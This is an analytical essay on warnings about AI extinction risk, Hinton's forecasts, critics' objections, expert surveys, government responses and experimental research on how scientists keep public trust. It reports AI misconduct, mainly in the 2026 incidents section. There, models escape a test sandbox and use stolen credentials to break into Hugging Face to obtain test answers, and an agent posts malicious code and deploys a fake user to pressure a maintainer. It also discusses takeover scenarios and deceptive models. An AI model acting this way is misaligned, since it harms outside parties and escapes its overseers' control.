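The next step in Hinton's argument was less secure. He expected that capable systems would seek more control because control helps with almost any goal, and that people would struggle to restrain systems cleverer than themselves. In 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. He has also said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he lowered it because other experts disagreed. Levy and Varley ask experts who trespass on other fields to defer in this way, and Hinton did so within his own field.

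The Center for AI Safety published the best-known warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the text short to overcome this. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as philosophers, lawyers, economists, and scientists who study the climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

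The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could honestly sign it, which helps explain how commercial rivals could agree on it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the singer Kate Bush.

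Bush's signature is some evidence of public support, but it is not evidence about AI itself. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 but did not sign this one.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made one famous forecast that can now be checked. In autumn 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

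The ten years ended in autumn 2026. By 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists and offering a record number of training places, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice for five years, at roughly 1,100 new trainees a year, the country would have had about 5,500 fewer radiologists, more than a tenth of its supply.

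The software did improve. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. But radiologists still read every scan, perform procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals also keep ordering more scans.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his claim about software, but not of his advice to stop training doctors. The advice depended on how hospitals work, which he misjudged despite knowing the technology.

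Warnings that AI will take over involve similar judgements, such as whether companies would hand control to systems they could not check. One bad forecast is not enough to judge how reliable Hinton is on those questions. Hinton says he also made the opposite mistake within his own field, where machines became capable much sooner than he expected.

### The case against the warnings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can get a probability from past cases, as insurers do, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but they have neither for human extinction by AI. They are left with personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event this rare.

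This is a strong objection to the numbers, including very low ones. It is weaker against the argument behind them, because researchers can test parts of the mechanism, for example by checking whether AI systems deceive the people who supervise them.

Other critics point to commercial motives. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open-source models. Strict licensing would be harder on a small rival than on Google. LeCun accused the heads of the leading laboratories of much the same thing.

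The motive is plausible for companies, but it doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left one, or Bengio, who works at a university. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a message from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that senior people speak more mildly to the press than in private. A motive also doesn't settle whether a claim is true. DuPont could expect to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, but chlorine from CFCs did destroy ozone.

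Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that AI is already causing harm, and that the harm comes from the people and companies that deploy it, for example by exploiting workers and concentrating power. They argued that talk of future superhuman minds takes attention away from those companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar complaints about discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments need to confront future dangers while they deal with present ones such as misinformation. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether the warnings distract people.

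The critics have some support among AI researchers. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team did not find the fixation on extinction that the headlines suggest. But asking researchers about their greatest worry does not measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher might put the chance at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

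Critics who say that expertise in machine learning does not extend to forecasting society can point to the radiology forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will change the world only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can absorb it, and computer science departments don't teach how that happens. One reply is to involve people who study it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that advanced AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, but they did not warn of extinction (CMS, 2026).

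Another reply is that nobody else has done much better. In a 2022 tournament, general forecasters with excellent records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. The general forecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but a single question is weak evidence for preferring their forecasts.

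### The incidents of 2026

For three years the two sides argued mostly about systems that did not exist. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Agents from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems that year.

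Nobody had told the models to do this, so the incidents confirmed part of the warnings, much as the discovery of chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere confirmed part of the case against CFCs. The incidents did not show that people would permanently lose control. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

The incidents did change who was warning. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI that automates its own development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that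 company founders now led a cause once led by sceptics and academics.

The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down, and some of them told Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network that they did not want a pause. Each company feared that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would overtake it. OpenAI also helped shape the wording, which Ng's followers can cite in support of their view. But the company also set back its own work somewhat by pausing parts of its frontier development after the break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

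Academics also changed their stance. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recalls that university researchers used to avoid speculation because earlier promises had given their field a bad name. According to the paper, so many capabilities now exist "that not much speculation is needed".

### The Hinton Lectures of November 2026

Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Oren Etzioni had used nearly the same distinction in 2014 to reassure people, but it had become less comforting by 2026 because companies were selling agents that pursue goals for hours.

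Hinton also said that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This is only an analogy, because people design and train AI systems, whereas animals do not design their rivals.

The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Wells (2026) quotes this opening accurately in *Driverless*, but under a subtitle with the much stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us".

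Christiano's reason was that companies train models to get high scores, and the models are learning to game the scoring. He described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person maintaining the software stood in its way, the agent set up a second agent posing as an ordinary user to argue for the change.

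In a podcast published on 16 November, Christiano put the danger of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". At a steady 10 per cent a year, the chance of a takeover within three years would be about 27 per cent. If none has happened by November 2029, the evidence will favour an estimate of 1 per cent a year over one of 10 per cent, but only by about 1.3 to 1. Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his two figures imply a roughly 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would lead to one.

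Christiano wanted something more specific than a general pause. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the methods from being stolen, which might take six to twelve months. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. Sagan lost standing among his peers because of his warnings, while Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, more than a year after he began his. Christiano was already warning of an imminent loss of control in September, and he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the safety committee.

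### What researchers estimate

Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Asilomar, led the largest survey to ask AI researchers about human extinction, which took place in late 2023. Among the 1,321 researchers who gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It also reports a median of 10 per cent from 241 language models asked the same question, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not an independent check.

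The same survey gives a reason to distrust such numbers, because researchers' answers to two questions that are close to equivalent differed by 69 years. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116.

Newer estimates use different definitions and time limits, so the table is no guide to a trend.

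| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Scientists in a July 2026 study | AI catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
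| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the scientists' from International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), and those of Hubinger, Irving and Williams from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These three spoke up in a debate about extinction, so they are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. The panel is the better guide to expert opinion, but it finished answering in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security experts, also closed too early to reflect the incidents,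 which it says would certainly have influenced its results.

Researchers may agree more about what to do. Tech Brew (2025) reported a 2025 survey in which four in ten researchers thought companies should not develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent thought they should. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so their wording may explain some of the apparent change.

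### What governments did

A warning's effect is easiest to see in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety eight days after the extinction statement, and he read the statement aloud in a speech shortly before the summit opened. This is better evidence of influence than Gorbachev's recollection of the nuclear winter warnings, because Sunak cited the warning at the time, in support of a particular decision. The summit was held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each created an institute to test advanced models.

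Even the summit had other causes besides the warning. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had already put AI on governments' agendas, and Sunak had announced an AI taskforce in April 2023. A summit would probably have happened anyway, but without the warning it might well have been about something else.

Political interest in the warnings soon faded, though the scientists had not withdrawn them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order requiring companies to report on their largest models. The American and British AI safety institutes survived but dropped the word "safety" from their names.

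The Trump administration then intervened more forcefully than its predecessor had. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its next model after officials found similar capabilities in it. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

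These measures followed three years of warnings about extinction, but there is little sign that the warnings caused them. Officials were reacting to what particular models could already do. An export control is meant to keep a technology away from foreigners and does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just estimated an even chance that a major government would restrict a model's release on safety grounds for the first time by 2030. The directive came two days after their survey closed, but it didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already on sale.

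Lawmakers who explained their positions that summer often mentioned the incidents. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called them "a warning shot to us all". Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited both the break-ins and the employees' letter when he called for mandatory rules in August. The break-ins and the letter came about a week apart, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

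The scientists' influence is easier to trace in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, as demanded in the 2025 statement. Sanders had discussed the danger with Hinton at a public event in November 2025. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and, according to Reason, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In a poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two thirds of voters supported the proposal, but Congress has not passed it. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

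Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. The change was smaller than these quotes suggest, because he had also said in September that "we can put guardrails", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Voters gave him at least as much reason to soften his tone as scientists did. In October, a month before the midterm elections, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. By then, the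 strictest restriction his government had placed on any model was the export control of June, which had lasted 19 days.

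## What AI-risk communicators can learn

The earlier warnings suggest some advice for people who warn about AI, but a handful of cases can't show whether the advice works. Social scientists have tested parts of it more directly, by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a message and comparing their reactions. The advice is to:

1. keep findings apart from policy proposals
2. publish a range, along with the assumption that drives it
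3. say beforehand what evidence would change the estimate
4. ask for rules that loosen or tighten as evidence comes in
5. choose speakers who work close to the question
6. avoid leading with the worst case

Of the advice in this section, publishing ranges has the best experimental support. Nobody seems to have tested flexible rules. Dramatic worst cases persuade people better than the advice assumes, at least for a while.

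Scientists who issue warnings usually start with public goodwill. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to engage more in society and policymaking. AI researchers may have less of this goodwill. Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because of worries about unintended consequences. A researcher who warns that AI is dangerous could equally confirm those worries or calm them.

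### Policies and parties

*The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* explains that theorists of democracy have argued that trust in science would be less polarised if scientists clearly separated their scientific claims from their political ones. The best-known experiment suggests that Americans don't much mind scientists proposing policies. In summer 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the most neutral version Wilson reported new evidence, such as carbon dioxide passing 400 parts per million, and in others he called for action or backed a particular policy.

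One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he urged action on climate change in general or argued for cutting emissions from coal power plants. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

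The experiment could easily have missed a small loss. With about 200 people reading each version, Kotcher's team had roughly an even chance of detecting a loss of a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Participants also read only one post and saw no rallies or television appearances. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

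Later results on advocacy and credibility vary. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 Dutch adults read either a neutral or an advocating version of a scientist's text about replacing garden paving with plants. Readers found the advocate more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. Few people object to planting gardens, so this was an easy test of advocacy. By contrast, *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy had to change.

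Taking sides between political parties damages trust much more. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reported an experiment with 4,260 Americans. Half read that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. Zhang then offered everyone articles about vaccines and new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the design asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement.

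Nature gained almost nothing in return. Biden supporters trusted its knowledge slightly more, and there was little sign that anyone changed their mind about the candidates. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, a drop that Kotcher's experiment would probably have missed. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed the damage to Nature but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general fell.

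Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political posts came from real tweets. Respondents rated strongly Republican academics 39 per cent less credible than neutral ones, strongly Democratic academics 11 per cent less credible, and moderate partisans 7 to 9 per cent less credible.

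People who warn about AI can therefore probably propose a policy without losing much trust, unless the policy is already associated with one party. Prohibiting superintelligence was not associated with one party in 2025, when both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed a call for it. A scientist who campaigns for a particular politician's bill risks more. Keeping findings separate from proposals also lets listeners accept the science while rejecting the remedy, a benefit these experiments did not measure.

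### Ranges and the assumptions behind them

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, for example that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, in this case 17,000 to 215,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined results as differences from the figure-only group, in standard deviations.

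| Way of stating the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and hardly affected their trust in its source, while a vague sentence reduced trust several times as much. The word "estimated" did not help, because readers did not notice that it expressed uncertainty. The team repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website, where giving an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent as "between 3.7% and 4.1%" had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

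All these figures described the present or the recent past, whereas a warning is about the future. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns came closer to testing a warning in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In December 2020 they told 2,165 people in Britain about a hypothetical COVID vaccine. Some participants saw only a best estimate of its effectiveness or safety, and others also saw a range. Seeing the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine.

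The researchers then announced that the vaccine had performed at the bad end of the range. Among participants who had read about its effectiveness, those who had seen the range beforehand were more willing to have the vaccine. Among those who had read about its safety, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. Publishing a range in advance can thus soften the effect of bad news. The Academy's 1976 range for ozone loss could have done this if more people had remembered it.

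Stedtnitz and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts. Such disagreement is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk, and scientists who warn about that risk can't hide it, because their opponents are also famous and give interviews.

The effect of stating uncertainty also depends on what the audience already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that stating uncertainty tends to lower trust among people who already agree with the evidence, compared with people who don't. A warner who listens mainly to supporters might therefore wrongly conclude that giving ranges lowers trust generally.

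A range is more useful if readers know what it depends on, because they then know what to argue about. The 2026 expert panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was five times as high for rapid progress in AI as for slow progress. Someone who disagrees with the panel about the speed of progress can see how much that matters. Explaining this may not win extra trust, since Stedtnitz and colleagues found that explaining the uncertainty worked about as well as giving the range alone.

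### Saying what would change the estimate

People tend to trust scientists less when they change their minds. In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments about COVID forecasting models with more than 6,000 Americans. Participants who read that scientists had reversed their projections trusted science less (Dolan 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*).

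A short explanation given in advance can prevent changes in official advice from reducing trust in the authorities who give it. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, reminded some participants how official advice on COVID had changed, for instance on masks, and gave others a version that stressed its consistency. Among 1,399 Americans, the reminder of changes lowered ratings of public health authorities' expertise and trustworthiness by nearly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but it had no such effect on participants who had first read a 98-word message explaining that good advice changes as evidence improves. Among participants given the version that stressed consistency, those who had read the message rated the authorities' expertise slightly lower than those who had not.

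Gretton and colleagues tested only a general notice that advice might change. Naming the evidence that would change it commits a communicator to more, and the closest study of this in AI had discouraging results. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

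One test seldom removes much of the uncertainty about a risk. Suppose a warner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceiving its developers. Suppose also that a deceptive model would fail a particular test half the time, and an honest one would always pass. If the model passes, the warner should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. Four passes on independent tests like this would lower it to below 1 per cent. But a deceptive model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others, so four passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

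People who warn about AI risk should say in advance what evidence would count for or against their warnings, because that makes it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result. Critics who expect AI to stay under control should likewise be able to say in advance what event would alarm them.

### Rules that can change in both directions

The case for flexible rules comes from history, since there is no comparable experiment. American officials relaxed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety accumulated, and governments tightened the ozone treaty as evidence of harm grew. Gretton and colleagues tested only changes towards more caution, and they point out that nobody knows whether relaxing advice also reduces trust. They suggest that people may be more forgiving of experts who began cautiously.

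One practical difficulty that matters more for AI than public trust does is deciding what should trigger a change. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The rule is flexible, but each company sets its own thresholds and can later move them.

The other difficulty is that some decisions cannot be reversed. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, so tightening the rules afterwards is too late for that model. Flexible rules therefore work best when they start strict and include a procedure for relaxing them. The NIH guidelines took so long to change partly because they had no such procedure.

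### Who should speak

The public may not care much whether scientists are speaking within their own field. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, senior academics and those at highly ranked universities seemed more credible, but an academic's field made no significant difference. This evidence is only indirect, because the researchers did not match fields to particular claims, but it suggests that a well-known physicist could talk about AI without most listeners objecting.

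If so, the reason to choose a speaker whose expertise is close to the question is accuracy, not persuasion. This supports DiPaolo's concern about novices. But Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who thought it more acceptable to express opinions within one's expertise than outside it.

A statement affects listeners more when they don't expect it from the speaker. Kreps and Kriner showed some participants a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the COVID models. Support for using the models to guide reopening fell by 13 per cent, as Cornell reported in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). Criticism from Republicans had no such effect, apparently because people expected it. Zhang similarly found that the endorsement damaged Nature two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it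 very unlikely as among those who had been sure of it.

By this logic, a warning about AI should carry most weight when it comes from someone with an evident reason not to give it. Hinton, who left a senior job at Google to speak freely, fits that description better than a campaigner. But such a speaker can still be wrong, and no one knows every part of the question well, as Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists showed. Several speakers, each keeping to the part they know, would be more reliable than one.

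### The worst case

Frightening messages win support, at least at first. Kreps and Kriner tested messages that emphasized the most alarming COVID projections, like an Atlantic article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". These messages raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent, mostly among people who knew less about science. The headline of Cornell's press release says nearly the opposite, that sensational communication erodes confidence in science. The researchers worried that this would happen later, when forecasts change, but they based that worry on the separate finding about reversals and did not follow the same people over time.

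Messages about AI have smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a comparison group that read none. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

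Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments mainly to find out whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Nature's editors had made that complaint in 2023, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. The experiments gave it little support. In one, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no drop in a later, larger experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

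Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence about readers of headlines, but legislators and research funders have limited time and money, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects among them. The study also measured 19 outcomes but not trust in the people giving the warnings, so it can't show whether leading with the worst case damages a warner's reputation.

Research on tornadoes suggests that frequent false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The obvious explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter.

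Other researchers doubt that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that they did not know how often their local tornado warnings were false. The actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Simmons and Sutter's study has the advantage of counting deaths instead of asking about intentions, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways too.

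In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to whether they followed the advice. When the advice included the probability of freezing, they followed it more and made better decisions. For AI, this suggests that warning of a worst case does less harm when the warning includes a probability, because listeners then know the worst case is unlikely. Sagan's forecast about the Kuwait oil fires would have damaged his credibility less if people had remembered it as a possibility rather than a prediction.

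### Schneider's double bind

Communicators who follow all this advice may still be ignored. Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had helped to popularise the term "nuclear autumn", told Discover magazine in 1989 that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, including doubts and caveats. But they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, he said, which requires public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make simplified, dramatic statements with little mention of any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

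Critics have often quoted Schneider's words about scary scenarios and left out the last sentence of the passage. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing for the American Physical Society, printed a version in which Schneider seemed to advise scientists to consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied that he had never said it. In the full passage he describes a dilemma and ends by hoping for honesty, though "we have to" was an unfortunate choice of words. He later recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer writings that explain the doubts.

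The experiments suggest that Schneider was partly right. Drama does win support, and Kreps and Kriner found that messages acknowledging nuance were less persuasive. But admitting doubt does less harm than he feared, since giving a numerical range barely affects trust in the person who gives it. A scientist can therefore describe the danger vividly and state the uncertainty precisely in the same interview, if the interviewer allows time for both.

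Quiet warnings have had mixed results. Hardly anyone noticed when Turing said on the radio in 1951 that machines might take control. But Crutzen and Birks's paper on smoke led to a congressional hearing a year before Sagan began publicizing nuclear winter, and his publicity apparently changed little in American policy.

The best argument against caution in warning about AI is that time may be short. A reputation is valuable because it makes people more likely to listen to the next warning. If Christiano is right that AI may take over within three years, credibility saved for 2035 is worth very little, and anyone who believes him would be foolish to soften a warning now to protect their professional standing.

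Everyone who sincerely expects an early disaster, including all those who have been mistaken, can argue that urgency justifies leaving out the uncertainty range. If the disaster doesn't come, people will also lose trust in others, such as researchers with a more modest warning about a later system. Urgency is a good reason to speak plainly and often, and to give a high probability if the speaker believes it. It doesn't justify leaving out the range, which takes only a few words to state.

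### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Many of the people warning about AI are also building it. Rowland did not make CFCs, and Berg's group stopped some of its own experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but their companies continued training larger models. They may sincerely think that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead, but a listener can reasonably wonder whether they believe their own warning. None of the experiments on trust covers this situation; the invented climate scientist Dave Wilson, for example, was not presented as a fossil fuel producer.

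Commercial interests are also harder to interpret for AI than they were for the ozone layer. DuPont stood to lose sales if CFCs were dangerous, so its doubts about the science deserved some suspicion. An AI company may gain from a warning, as Ng argued, or lose from one that leads to a pause, so a financial stake alone doesn't show which way a speaker is biased. Asking whether the warner would lose anything under their own proposal is more informative.

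The evidence on AI also changes faster. The ozone forecasts confused the public by changing every few years, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face made the 2026 expert panel's estimates look dated within two months. Research on communication becomes outdated too. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people in the first half of 2024, when an AI system breaking out of a test was still hypothetical, so the same headlines might have a different effect now.

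The most important difference is that the two sides of the AI dispute do not agree on what measurement would settle it. Measurements and experiments largely settled the arguments about the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, and both sides of the nuclear winter dispute know what data they lack. Without such agreement about AI, each side could read the Hugging Face break-in as support for its own view.

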